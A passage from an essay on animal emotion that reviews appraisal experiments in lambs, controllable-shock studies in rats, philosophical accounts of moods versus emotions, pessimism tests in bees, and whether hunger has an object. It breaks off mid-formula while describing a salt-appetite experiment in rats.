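Yeo and Ong's review, *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions*, shows roughly how well the narrower predictions have held up in humans. It combines 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Of the links that theorists had predicted, 75.0% were statistically significant, and the average correlation was .33. This is respectable for psychology, but it means that differences in one appraisal account for only about 11% of the differences in an emotion. The review also found many links that nobody had predicted, with an average correlation of .27. Some of these may be real and missing from the theories. Others could arise because people who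 feel bad answer all the questions negatively, and it is hard to distinguish these from real links using ratings alone.

### The French lambs

A group at INRA, the French agricultural research institute, tried to study appraisal without ratings. Veissier and colleagues explain that they chose sheep because sheep have moderate cognitive abilities, so if sheep use these checks, most other farm animals probably do too. For years, the researchers used much the same basic method. They trained a sheep to eat alone in a small chamber, made something happen at the food trough, and recorded the sheep's heart rate, movements and ears. They tried to vary only one check at a time.

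Désiré, Veissier and colleagues (2004), in *On the way to assess emotions in animals*, tested how lambs respond to suddenness, novelty and unpredictability. When something appeared suddenly, the lambs startled and their hearts sped up. When something was new to them, they turned towards it, and activity increased in the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. Suddenness and novelty had different effects, as Scherer's view predicts. There was no clear evidence that the lambs could detect whether an event was predictable.

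Désiré, Veissier and colleagues (2006), in *Appraisal process in sheep (Ovis aries)*, combined the first two checks. They showed lambs a familiar or unfamiliar object that appeared either quickly or slowly. Veissier and colleagues describe a piece of cloth that came down behind the trough at 88 centimetres per second for some animals and at 6 for others. Suddenness again startled the lambs and raised their heart rate, and unfamiliarity again made them orient to the object. When the object was both sudden and unfamiliar, the rise in heart rate and the orienting were stronger. So the result of one check changed the response to another, which would be surprising if each response were a separate reflex.

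*Emotional experience in sheep* (Greiveldinger, Veissier and Boissy, 2007) tested whether lambs react less to the sudden fall of an object when they can predict it. Lambs that saw a light come on beforehand startled less, had a weaker cardiac response and spent more time eating than lambs given no signal. In another comparison, lambs for which the event came at regular intervals bleated less and left less of their food than lambs for which it came at random. The paper takes these results as support for emotional experience in sheep. A more modest reading is that the lambs had learned what the light meant and could brace themselves. Even on that reading, they were responding to more than the falling object, which was the same with and without the light.

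The group also studied expectations. They taught sheep to break a light beam with their muzzles to get food, then cut the reward for some of them from 50 grams of pellets to 10. These sheep walked about, their hearts beat faster, and they moved their ears differently from sheep that had only ever received 10 grams. Both groups were now getting the same amount, so the difference must have come from what the first group was used to. *The ability of lambs to form expectations* found similar responses when the food stopped altogether, and suggests that lambs whose reward shrinks may feel despair. However, levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not consistently follow the changes in reward.

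To test the check on standards, the researchers used dominance rank. They established which of 48 sheep dominated which, then dropped an object in front of a sheep whose companion was either dominant or subordinate to it. Sheep with a dominant companion often looked at it and their heart rates rose more, while sheep with a subordinate companion backed further away from the trough. Veissier and colleagues call these differences subtle and say they need confirmation. Dominance is also a doubtful example of a norm, because a sheep has good reason to watch an animal that may push it around, whether or not it has any idea of how it ought to behave.

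### Ears, fear and anger

The experiment closest to the break-in tested how having control affects sheep's reactions. From time to time, an air blower above the trough came on and stopped the sheep from eating. Half of the sheep could end the blast by putting their muzzles through a beam. The researchers paired each of the other sheep with one of these, so that both blowers came on and went off at the same times, whatever the sheep without control did. The sheep without control bleated four times as often and had higher heart rates. When the blast began, they turned their ears back, while the sheep with control pointed theirs forward.

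Boissy, Aubert and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive sciences to relate ear postures to emotions in sheep*, tried to use such differences to identify emotions. Two observers independently coded the ear positions of ten filmed ewes, which revealed four main postures: flat to the sides, raised, backward and asymmetric. The researchers then recorded these postures in 32 ewes that saw a scarf appear, 22 that worked for food (half of them after their reward had shrunk) and 24 in the air-blower test. Flat ears went with undisturbed eating and asymmetric ears with sudden events. Ewes whose reward had shrunk held their ears backward for longer than the rest. In the blower test, ewes with control raised their ears for longer, and those without control turned them back more. The researchers conclude that backward ears express fear, raised ears anger and asymmetric ears surprise.

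The researchers' own figures make it doubtful that raised ears indicate anger. When an unfamiliar scarf came down slowly for the first time, the ewes kept their ears raised for about 12 seconds on average and backward for about 5. When a familiar scarf moved just as slowly, they kept their ears raised for about 3 seconds. The ewes had no control over the scarf and no obvious reason to be angry with it. More likely, they were paying attention to it. Attention would also explain the air-blower result, since a ewe about to perform a trained action to get her food back has something to attend to. The researchers allow for this when they write that raised ears indicate anger "or at least some preparation of an active response".

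Reading backward ears as fear has a different problem, because it doesn't follow from the theory the researchers are using. Scherer's group predicts despair when control is very low, so a sheep that cannot stop the blower should be in despair. Fear may still be the right name for its state.

Veissier and colleagues go further and conclude that sheep can feel fear, anger, rage, despair, boredom, disgust and happiness, because sheep respond to the checks that these emotions depend on in humans. This conclusion is premature, because they cite the same five checks as evidence for both boredom and despair, although the two emotions require nearly opposite results on several of them. An animal that is sensitive to each check separately may not combine them as humans do, and *Appraisal processes and emotional responses in sheep*, a thesis from the same group, calls for studies of combinations. Veissier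 and colleagues also assume, while admitting that this is debatable, that an animal feels the emotion if checks that require some cognition alter its responses.

The evidence from lambs shows only that they respond differently to physically similar events depending on what they have met before, what they expect and what they can do about the event. Appraisal theorists had listed these same variables for humans.

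### One shock, two rats

The yoked design is much older than the air blower. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier trace it to an accident in the 1960s. Two graduate students had given dogs 64 pairings of a tone and an unavoidable shock. When the dogs were later put in a different box, most failed to learn to escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier, which other dogs learned easily. Seligman and Maier suspected that the lack of control was the cause. In 1967 they compared dogs that could end each shock by pressing a panel, yoked dogs whose shocks ended when their partners pressed, and dogs that received no shock. Only the yoked dogs later failed to escape.

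In the version for rats, each animal sits in a small box with electrodes fixed to its tail and a wheel in front of its paws. One rat can end each shock by turning its wheel. Turning the wheel does nothing for the other rat, whose shocks start and stop with the first rat's. Both rats therefore receive physically identical shocks, so any difference between them must come from whether they can control the shocks.

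Maier and Seligman defined control by comparing the chance that the shock ends if the animal takes a particular action with the chance that it ends if the animal doesn't. If the two differ, the animal has some control. For the yoked rat, they are equal whatever the action. The rat may happen to turn its wheel just as its partner ends the shock, so if it noticed only what followed its own actions, it could easily conclude that turning the wheel had worked. To recognise that it has no control, it must also consider what happens when it does nothing.

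Maier and Seligman's *Learned Helplessness* (1976) attributed the yoked animals' failure to their lack of control over the original shocks. On this account, the animal learns that nothing it does makes a difference, expects the same in future and stops trying. This is very close to what appraisal theorists call an appraisal of low coping potential.

Maier and Seligman have since reversed the explanation. Baratta and colleagues now hold that prolonged shock produces passivity and heightened fear by strongly activating serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. The animal doesn't have to learn that it is helpless. If it can end the shocks, its medial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the serotonin cells.

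The main evidence comes from experiments that separate having control from detecting it. When researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, rats with a working wheel still turned it as well as ever and ended their shocks, but afterwards they were as passive and fearful as rats that had had no control. Activating the same region protected yoked rats, even though their wheels did nothing. Female rats with a working wheel also end their shocks efficiently, but control does not normally protect them. They seem to learn to turn the wheel as a habit, through a system that does not track whether an action makes a difference. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, they shifted towards goal-directed learning, which does track this, and control then protected them too.

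These results fit Moors's condition better than any questionnaire could. Control protects a rat only if its brain registers that control. The results are good evidence that rats evaluate, without words, something like their ability to cope.

In the 1976 account, the passive rat has evaluated its situation and concluded that nothing it does will help. In the newer account, the passive rat has simply been through a lot of shock, and the resilient rat is the one that has evaluated its situation. A theorist can therefore no longer rely on the original interpretation to argue that helplessness is an emotion because it results from an appraisal of uncontrollability.

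Control also leaves some effects of shock unchanged. Rats that can end the shocks lose their preference for sugar water as much as rats that can't, and they too run less on their wheels afterwards. Stress hormones rise by the same amount in both groups. Baratta and colleagues conclude that control acts only through particular circuits, and that controllable shock isn't simply milder or less unpleasant. This counts somewhat against the idea that appraisal turns one central state up or down.

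### Is the state about the shock?

Even if rats and lambs appraise events, the resulting states may not be about those events, just as a gloomy mood may not be about the setbacks that led to it.

None of the measurements of the lambs would distinguish distress about the air blower from distress in general. A sheep that was upset, but not about anything in particular, could also bleat, turn its ears back and have a racing heart. The best candidate for a directed response is that the sheep looked towards an unfamiliar object. But, as with the dog and the vacuum cleaner, perhaps only the perception has an object. It would help to compare a sheep's responses to the blower it cannot stop with its responses to another nuisance in the same chamber, but the study did not do this.

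The evidence suggests that the rats' state is not directed at a particular object. After uncontrollable shocks to the tail, they fail to escape from a different kind of shock in a different box. They also fight less, eat and drink less, sleep badly and avoid company, and five minutes with a young rat sets off a large release of serotonin. These effects fade after two or three days. A state that affects eating, sleep and social behaviour looks much more like a mood than like fear of the tail shock. The protective effect of control is just as general. Rats that had ended their own shocks coped better when another rat defeated them a week later, even though this happened on a different floor with different experimenters. Baratta, Christianson and colleagues gave rats shocks with or without control seven days before training them to fear something in another environment, to test whether the earlier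 experience would carry over.

Sheep can show the same kind of spread. In *Long-term exposure to unpredictable and uncontrollable aversive events alters fearfulness in sheep*, the researchers exposed 24 of 48 lambs to a variety of such events every day for six weeks. This changed the lambs' fearfulness, which the researchers define as a tendency to be frightened by many kinds of alarming event.

An appraisal theorist could reply that if the appraisal is part of the emotion and not only its cause, then at least part of the emotion is about the shock. Deonna and Scherer could use this to keep the object in their definition. The reply is plausible for the rat while the current is on, provided that its appraisal singles out the shock and does not just register that things are going badly. The reply does not work for the rat in the other box two days later, because the shock and its appraisal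 are over by then, and whatever keeps the rat from jumping the barrier need not be about either.

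## Does having an object separate emotions from moods?

The shocked rats' lasting state looked like a mood because it did not seem to be about the shocks. That reasoning depends on the standard view that emotions have objects and moods do not.

Mendelovici (2013), in *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, notes that the usual ways of telling emotions from moods, such as how long they last and whether they have a specific cause, can give conflicting results. A man can stay angry with his brother for years, and a woman can feel elated for five minutes for no reason she can name. Mendelovici treats the apparent lack of an object as the defining difference, which makes the standard view that emotions have objects and moods do not true by definition. That view is a discovery only if one first identifies moods in some other way, such as by how long they last, and then finds that they have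 no objects.

### Moods about nothing

The simplest explanation of why moods seem to be about nothing is that they are about nothing. Eric Lormand defended this view in 1985. *Affect without Object* (Price, 2006) uses a story to present Lormand's two arguments. Annie comes home from work in an irritable mood. While she is making dinner, her colleague Bill rings about a problem at work, and she snaps at him and slams down the phone. She is angry with Bill for ringing her at home, but she was irritable before he rang, and her irritability wasn't about him or anyone else.

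Lormand also argues that emotions and moods explain behaviour differently. If Annie snapped because she was angry with Bill for ringing, we know her reason, but if she snapped because she was irritable, we know only a cause, much as if she had been tired. Cassaghi (2022), in *I Don't Feel like That!*, makes a similar point about a woman called Benny who runs out of a room. "Because she feared" is an incomplete explanation, since we want to know what she feared, but "because she was anxious" is complete. Cassaghi reports that Deonna and Teroni also think moods have no objects, and that they point out that people use a bad mood to excuse what they did, not to justify it.

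Price doesn't find Lormand's arguments decisive. The judgement that it is raining isn't about any particular thing, but it still has content, so a mood could have content without having a particular object. A state with content can also explain behaviour without supplying a reason for it. Suppose Annie agrees to Bill's request for a pay rise because she has noticed a spider coming towards her. Her noticing the spider has content and explains why she agrees, but it isn't her reason for agreeing. These replies show only that moods could have content.

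### Moods about everything

Robert Solomon thought that moods do have content, though very general content. He called them "metaphysical generalizations of the emotions" and placed both on one scale, from reactions to specific things to responses to the whole world. Peter Goldie likewise held that moods differ from emotions only in degree, because their objects are less specific. This view explains why irritability is so much like anger and why it affects Annie's response to whatever comes along, whether Bill or a pan that boils over. It also fits with depressed people often saying that everything is pointless.

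In *Representationalism and the Intentionality of Moods*, Hatzimoysis (2017) raises three objections to the view that moods are about the world as a whole. First, it is unclear what "the world" means, since it could be one all-inclusive situation or a huge collection of things. Second, ordinary people may not be able to represent anything so large, and a bee is even less likely to. Third, someone can be outraged with the whole world, and that is an intense emotion, not a mood. The third objection is awkward for Solomon, whose scale would put such outrage at the same end as moods. Cassaghi adds that if Benny's anxiety presents everything as dangerous, it gives her no reason to leave the room, because outside would seem dangerous too.

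Bordini (2017), in *Not in the Mood for Intentionalism*, poses a dilemma for the theory that moods are about the world as a whole. If every mood clearly presented the world as being a certain way, nobody would have been puzzled about what moods represent. But if some moods feel as if they are about nothing, the theory cannot explain how gloom about nothing in particular differs from gloom about the state of the world, because it gives both the same content. Solomon could reply that people are sometimes wrong about what their moods are about. They may be, but this reply would weaken his best evidence, which is what people in moods say.

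### Scariness without anything scary

In *Intentionalism about moods*, Mendelovici (2013) proposes that some moods have no object but still have content. As an intentionalist, she thinks that what an experience feels like is entirely a matter of what it represents. When someone fears a dog, the scariness they experience seems to belong to the dog. In an anxious mood, she suggests, the person represents the same scariness without attaching it to anything. She compares this to having the idea of a cat in mind without thinking that anything is a cat. On her view, a mood has something like an emotion's formal object and lacks only the particular object.

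Mendelovici argues that fear and an anxious mood involve the same felt quality, and that since this quality represents a property in fear, it must also represent one in the mood. Bordini replies that the same thing can play different roles in different settings. Being tall helps basketball players score, but it doesn't follow that it helps table tennis players. Conclusions about the quality in general would have to take account of moods as well as emotions, and in moods it seems to belong to the experience itself, not to anything the experience represents. This is a good objection to Mendelovici's argument, though her conclusion could still be true. Both rely on introspection, so neither helps much with animals.

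One of Mendelovici's footnotes is more useful for that purpose. She imagines someone with an intense fear of dogs who meets one and whose fear then seems to spread to an innocent passer-by or a ringing phone. She thinks the person is afraid of the dog and is also in a mood that feels similar, perhaps with some additional fears, such as a fear of the passer-by. She does not think this is a single emotion directed at all of these things. If she is right, fear that spreads to unrelated things is evidence of a mood, even when the person also has an emotion with a clear object.

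### Waking up in a panic

Price describes a woman, Dannie, who wakes in the night in a panic. The next day, she insists that she wasn't afraid of anything in particular and just had an overwhelming feeling that something terrible was about to happen. Most people would call her sudden, intense panic an emotion, but it counts as a mood if any state without an object is a mood.

Goldie thinks that fear on waking has an object, such as the dark or a strange noise. Price agrees that it often does, but thinks it has none in cases like Dannie's. Someone who shares Solomon's view could call her panic a very intense and short-lived mood, but then panic would differ from ordinary moods in intensity and duration rather than in having an object.

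Price proposes that moods are *states of vigilance*, though she discusses only irritability and apprehension and presents her view only as a serious possibility. Anger prepares a person to deal with an offence that has already happened, whereas irritability prepares them for surroundings in which offences are more likely than usual. An irritable person is less likely to miss a jibe and reacts to it more strongly. For Price, the state behind Annie's mood represents, roughly, that people are more likely than usual to behave offensively towards her in the near future. The mood is not about Bill, but it makes her quick to get angry with someone like him.

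Like Prinz, Price relies on teleosemantics. For a mood to have this content, it must sometimes have helped people respond to such surroundings and sometimes have carried information about them. Annie might be irritable because she has had a run of annoyances, or because she expects her difficult father to ring, and either would be some evidence of trouble ahead. Or she might have had too much coffee, in which case her mood is a false alarm. Price allows that moods may be false alarms most of the time.

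This gives Price two ways to distinguish Dannie's panic from an apprehensive mood. Panic represents a threat as present, while apprehension represents one as likely. Researchers who study rodents often distinguish fear from anxiety along similar lines. Panic also motivates action, so Dannie should feel an urge to flee, or be torn between running and hiding, whereas an apprehensive person is only poised to flee. Price cites evidence that people in objectless panic do have a strong urge to flee, though researchers dispute whether the panic produces this urge directly or people just want to escape an unpleasant feeling. Solomon's view makes it harder to explain why moods don't motivate action. If everything seems threatening to an apprehensive person, they should want to run from everything, or at least cower.

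Benny may be a counterexample to Price, because her anxiety alone seems to explain why she runs out of the room. Price could answer that Benny's anxiety made her afraid of something in the room, and the fear made her run. Hatzimoysis objects to any theory that makes moods and emotions so different in kind, because two emotions can differ from each other more than an emotion differs from the mood it leaves behind. Price's standard for having content is also low, since even the visual signal that makes us blink meets it. Bordini's arguments have less force against Price, because they concern how moods feel, while Price relies on what moods are for.

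### How to measure pessimism

All of these theories allow a mood to affect responses to things unrelated to its cause. An experiment that confirms generalization, as Anderson and Adolphs define it, may therefore have detected a mood.

The *judgement-bias test* is a good example. Researchers developed it for rats in 2004, and Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*, says more than 200 studies have followed. It is based on the finding that people in negative states, such as anxiety, tend to expect the worst when something is ambiguous. Researchers first teach animals that one cue means something good and that a similar cue means something bad or less good. They then give some of the animals a pleasant or unpleasant experience, and finally present cues that lie between the two learned ones. An animal that responds as if such a cue means something bad counts as pessimistic.

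The test works only if the cues are unrelated to the experience. If researchers shook bees in the presence of a lemon smell and the bees later avoided lemon, they would probably have learned that lemon predicts shaking, which would explain the avoidance without pessimism. The researchers therefore choose cues unrelated to the shaking, and any change they measure is a change in the response to something else. The test would not show whether a bee was also afraid of the machine that shook it, so a positive result is compatible with an emotion that has an object but is not evidence of one.

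### Shaken honeybees

Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) were the first to try the test on an invertebrate, in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*. They put honeybees in small harnesses and trained them with two mixtures of the same two odours. A one-to-nine mixture came with sugar water, and a nine-to-one mixture came with either bitter quinine or weaker sugar water. Over twelve trials, the bees learned to extend their mouthparts to the first mixture but not to the second.

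The researchers then shook about half of the bees for 60 seconds on a laboratory mixer, to imitate an attack by a predator such as a honey badger. Within five minutes they began testing all the bees with both mixtures and three new ones in between. The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 control bees to respond to the mixture previously paired with quinine or weak sugar, and to the new mixture most similar to it. They responded to the good mixture as often as the control bees did, so they had not lost interest in food. In a separate group of bees, shaking roughly halved the level of dopamine in the blood and also lowered serotonin and octopamine, another signalling chemical.

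Shaking had its biggest effect on a mixture that the bees already knew, which is odd for a test of ambiguity. Bateson and colleagues explain that the task was difficult and that some control bees still responded to the bad mixture as if it were the good one. Alternatively, the shaken bees may have become better at telling the odours apart, in which case they may not have been pessimistic.

Bateson and colleagues say they had no reason to expect shaking to turn bees towards or away from either odour. This makes the experiment a more convincing test of pessimism, but it also means the results don't show the bees' attitude to being shaken. The researchers conclude that the bees were in a negative emotional state, and argue that it would be inconsistent to accept pessimism as evidence of anxiety in dogs and rats but not in bees. That is fair, but it would also be consistent to conclude that the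 test detects moods in all three. *Shedding light*, a paper on adapting the test for reptiles, interprets the results as signs of a long-term affective state, which sounds much more like a mood than an emotion.

The bees' state is hard to classify partly because it has some features typical of emotions and others typical of moods. Like an emotion, it had a specific cause, and the researchers measured it only minutes later. But the only effect they measured on the bees' judgement involved odours unrelated to the cause, which is more typical of a mood. A response to one minute of shaking might well be episodic enough to count as an emotion by the standards of Adolphs's 2026 list, but the experiment did not test whether the bees represented the shaking.

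### Bumblebees that have to choose

The honeybees could only respond or not respond, so anything that made them less responsive might look like pessimism. Critics have suggested that motivation, arousal or attention could explain such results. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* replies that motivation is itself a mental state, so appealing to it merely replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. But hunger also motivates animals, so this reply does little to help distinguish emotions from other states.

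Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, trained bumblebees to choose between two chambers. For some bees, a blue screen meant strong sugar water in the left chamber and a green screen meant weaker sugar water in the right one, with plain water in the other chamber each time. The colours and sides varied from bee to bee. Before each test, the researchers shook 16 bees for a minute, trapped another 16 under a sponge for three seconds, and left 16 control bees undisturbed. They then showed the bees the two colours they had learned and three colours in between.

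Every bee made a choice each time and went to the correct chamber for the colours it had learned. When the colour was in between, the stressed bees were more likely than control bees to choose the chamber where they had found the weaker sugar. On a scale from 1 (the colour for strong sugar) to 5 (the colour for weak sugar), the researchers estimated that control bees were equally likely to choose either chamber at 3.38, shaken bees at 2.55 and trapped bees at 2.68. According to their model, the shaken bees behaved as if the chance of strong sugar was about 6%, or 18% if stress had made both sugars equally attractive to them. The actual chance during training was 50%. The researchers found the size of the shift surprising.

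Lack of appetite does not seem to explain the shift, because stressed bees in a separate group drank as fast as the controls. The trapped bees also chose faster than the controls, so researchers who measured only speed could have mistaken the effect for optimism. This experiment gives better evidence of pessimism than the honeybee experiment, although the person who ran the tests and scored the videos knew which bees had been stressed.

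Pleasant experiences have the opposite effect. Mendl describes experiments from 2025 in which an unexpected drop of concentrated sugar water made bumblebees quicker to visit flowers of an in-between colour. In a T-shaped maze, with 48 bees per group, bees that had received sugar were more likely to choose the arm associated with the richer reward. Bees that had spent 30 seconds with a rewarded bee also became quicker to visit the flowers, but not if they had met in the dark. Mendl takes this as evidence that a positive state can pass from one bee to another. If so, it is even harder to say what the second bee's state is about, because that bee had received no sugar.

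Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, offer another explanation for optimism in bees. Animals that learn to tell a good cue from a bad one often show *peak shift*, responding as strongly or more strongly to a new cue slightly further from the bad one. Strang and Muth gave some bumblebees a drop of sugar and let them choose among flowers of six colours, including some on the far side of the rewarded colour from the unrewarded one. Compared with control bees, these bees visited the ambiguous colour next to the rewarded one more often, but tended to visit the colour just beyond the rewarded one less often. The sugar seemed to have reduced peak shift. When the researchers changed the training so that there was no peak shift, the sugar made no difference.

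This does not rule out an emotion or mood, because something must still have changed how the bees sorted the colours. But if Strang and Muth are right, the sugar changed their responses to a whole range of colours, which gives even less reason to think the bees' state was about a particular thing. Strang and Muth also cite a study in which underfed sheep behaved more optimistically, so even hunger can have effects that look like a good mood.

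### A running total

If the stressed bumblebees were in a mood, it differed somewhat from the kind Price describes. Her apprehensive person looks out for threats, so an apprehensive bee should look out for predators, but these bees expected less sugar. Procenko and colleagues suggest that such caution may help in a dangerous place where rich rewards are unlikely. The results would also make sense if the bees kept a general estimate of how well things were going and an attack lowered it.

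Daniel Nettle and Melissa Bateson proposed in 2012 that emotions are responses to specific kinds of situation, whereas moods are longer-lasting changes, caused by earlier experience, in how readily an individual responds to good or bad events. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues propose that mood represents the momentum of recent outcomes, meaning whether things have been turning out better or worse than expected. This can be useful because outcomes are often connected. If one bush has more berries than usual after a wet spring, the others probably do too, and an animal in a good mood doesn't have to learn this separately for each bush.

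*Navigating Uncertainty* gives a version of the model by Eran Eldar and Yael Niv, in which mood is a single number that changes after every outcome:

new mood = old mood + η × (outcome − expected outcome − old mood)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly mood changes, and a further step keeps mood between −1 and 1. Suppose η is 0.2 and Annie starts the day with a mood of 0. She expects her coffee, her train and her lunch to be worth 0.5 each, but each turns out to be worth nothing. Her mood falls to about −0.1 after the coffee, −0.18 after the train and −0.24 after lunch. Mood also changes how good the next outcome seems. On one setting of the model, something worth 1 would now seem worth only about 0.85 to her.

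Nothing in the number −0.24 shows that the coffee was what went wrong, and three different disappointments of the same size would have had the same effect. *Navigating Uncertainty* describes mood in this model as independent of state or context. Mood therefore does not need a particular object to adjust how Annie learns from and responds to whatever comes next.

Some evidence for this comes from humans. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports that a similar running total explained about two thirds of the variation in people's momentary mood during a laboratory gambling task, and just under half in a clinical sample. Surprise at a gamble's outcome mattered more than how good the gamble had looked beforehand. But some people who rate their happiness shortly after a bet may be pleased about winning it, which would be an emotion, so a good fit does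 not show that the ratings measure only mood.

A running total might still be about something in a weak sense. By Price's standard, it could represent that things in general are getting better or worse, if its function is to carry that information. It would then be somewhat like Solomon's moods, but the bee wouldn't need any idea of the world as a whole.

### What the criterion can and cannot do

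Whether having an object separates emotions from moods depends on the theory. Lormand holds that emotions are about something and moods are not, but he then has to explain what Dannie's panic was. Solomon and Goldie see only a difference of degree. Mendelovici does separate the two, but she allows a single fright to involve both an emotion and a mood. Price distinguishes emotions, which respond to a threat now, from moods, which keep us ready for one later, so she can count panic as an emotion even though it has no particular object.

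The theories agree much more about states that have a particular object. None of these philosophers thinks that an ordinary mood is about one particular dog or colleague, so on all their theories, good evidence that an animal's state is directed at a particular thing would favour calling it an emotion rather than a mood. A lack of such evidence shows much less, because the state could still be like Dannie's panic, or it could have an object that the experimenters never tested for, as the shaken bees' state might.

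Generalization can help to rule out a reflex but not a mood, so checking for an object is a useful additional test. To find out whether a shaken bee is afraid of something, researchers would also have to compare how it responds to the thing that shook it with how it responds to other, equally alarming things. Some psychologists, however, argue that human emotions affect responses to unrelated things just as moods do, and are no more directed than moods.

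## Does having an object separate emotions from drives such as hunger?

Drives, like moods, are a problem for the criterion that an emotion must have an object. Drives seem to be about something, since a hungry person wants food and a thirsty person wants water. If being directed at something makes a state an emotion, hunger could qualify while gloom, a mood that seems to have no object, would not. Adolphs excludes hunger from his 2026 list on the grounds that it is not about a stimulus in the environment. But food is a stimulus in the environment, and a hungry person may think of little else.

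Some psychologists would count hunger as an emotion. McCullough (2021), in *Hunger*, argues that hunger looks very much like an emotion on the view that evolutionary psychologists tend to favour, because it is a psychological state that deals with a particular problem of survival. It even changes which risks are worth taking, since a bitter plant can be worth eating for a starving person even if it is slightly poisonous. But thirst and breathlessness also deal with problems of survival, so this view gives no way to distinguish emotions from drives in general.

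Adolphs and Andler argue that feelings do not distinguish emotions from drives either. If a feeling counts as emotional because it comes with something else, such as an appraisal, they say that this other thing is what distinguishes the emotion. People also seem to confuse the two kinds of feeling. The psychologists MacCormack and Lindquist, who studied why people get "hangry", propose that people experience hunger as an emotion only when they are in a negative situation and interpret what they feel as, say, anger.

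### A general desire to eat

The philosopher Daniel Shargel denies that hunger has an object. He thinks that when people say they are hungry for ice cream, they mean that they want ice cream and that hunger has strengthened this desire. In his view, hunger itself only regulates a general desire to eat. The desire for tempting food can remain after the hunger has gone.

Shargel thinks fear works the same way. People want to avoid harm even when they are not afraid, which is why a driver happily listening to music does not swerve into a tree. If a man sees a large spider on his desk, fear strengthens this desire. The desire, together with his belief about where the spider is, explains why he moves away from it, so the fear need not be about the spider. If Shargel is right, having an object cannot separate emotions from drives, because neither has one. His argument about fear depends on experiments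 with people, but his account of hunger can be assessed without them.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin also distinguishes basic drives from desires in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), partly because experiments show that the two influence action differently. *On the origin of the reward function* describes one such experiment, in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat until they were full. Research of this kind suggests that animals have to learn how a food's value to them changes with their state, such as whether they are hungry. If hunger were itself a desire for that food, they would not need to learn this.

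Matthen disagrees in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, arguing that hunger is a desire that does not depend on other mental states. His example is his dog, which eats what is in its bowl without knowing that eating will restore its energy or make it less hungry. He holds that hunger is directed at the action of eating rather than at any piece of food. He contrasts it with pleasure and disgust, through which we evaluate the things we might eat.

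A desire to eat has what de Sousa calls a propositional object, that one eats, but it has no target. This can't be a reason to exclude hunger, because the fear of falling that a person feels on the swaying bridge has no target either. If Matthen is right, hunger passes the test of having an object, whereas if Shargel is right, both hunger and fear fail it. The test therefore separates hunger from fear only if Shargel's description fits hunger but not fear.

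### An order to eat

Alternatively, hunger may have a different kind of content from fear. In *What the Body Commands*, Klein (2015) argues that a pain is a sensation whose content is a command to protect the injured part of the body, and he treats hunger and thirst similarly. Richard Hall had made a similar proposal about itches. On this view, called *imperativism*, the content of hunger is something like the command "Eat!"

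Fear of a snake represents the snake as dangerous, and that can be false. If hunger is instead like the command "Eat!", it can only be obeyed or disobeyed. The command ascribes no property to the food, so hunger would have nothing like fear's formal object, which is danger. A philosopher could then accept that hunger is directed at eating and still deny that it is directed in the way fear is.

A command moves only people who accept the authority behind it, and Klein thinks people accept the authority of their own bodies. According to a review of Klein's *What the Body Commands*, he uses this idea to explain pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but do not withdraw from what causes it, or even from objects that someone jabs towards them. He thinks brain damage has removed their concern for their bodies, so the commands no longer have authority over them. Matthen objects that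 hunger doesn't depend on accepting an authority. Being hungry is enough to give a person a reason to eat, and the dog surely doesn't recognise its body as an authority.

Kononova (2025) argues in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives* that imperativism also has difficulty explaining why drives feel like bodily sensations. The rival view, that drives only report on the state of the body, fails to explain why they motivate. She rejects the compromise that drives both issue commands and report on the body, and suggests that their content has more than one layer.

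The compromise would be awkward for Adolphs, whose 2026 list requires an emotion to involve a "pushmi-pullyu" representation of this kind. If hunger meant "energy is low, so eat", it would have this form too. The form alone would not exclude hunger, but Adolphs could still exclude it because it describes the body and not the surroundings.

Imperativism has a similar limitation. Fear also comes with an urge to act, so if urges are commands, fear contains a command too. The command would distinguish hunger from fear only if hunger also lacked the evaluation that fear involves.

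### Needs and evaluations

Matthen thinks hunger lacks an evaluation. A sad person has evaluated something as a loss, and can respond by mourning, seeking solitude or concentrating on work. A hungry person is motivated to eat without having evaluated the situation in a way that makes eating desirable. This suggests a third answer, that emotions involve evaluating situations against the subject's concerns, whereas drives register bodily needs.

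The second half of this answer is too simple, because hunger depends on much more than present need, as Matthen's own examples show. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when food smells delicious, and even when they wrongly believe that they ate less than usual at their last meal. He says all of these make the body release ghrelin, a hormone that produces hunger. He thinks such cues are useful because they help keep the body's store of energy at a healthy level. Eating at regular times limits the ups and downs in that store, and eating rich food when it is available makes sense because there may be none later.

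Appraisal may not separate emotions from drives such as hunger either. Some theorists count an unlearned link between shaking ground and tense muscles as an appraisal. By that standard, a link between low blood sugar and eating could be one too.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, makes it harder still to say that drives involve no evaluation. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. When one lever came out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a solution three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against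 the opposite wall.

The researchers then gave the rats injections that made them short of sodium, which they had never been before. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Most of them also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they like a taste. They found the sugar lever no more attractive than before and went on ignoring the third lever. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the salt lever attracted them less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

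Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model in which a cue's present attraction depends on both past learning and the current state of the body. Leaving out a term for later events, it is roughly:

attraction = learned value + log κ

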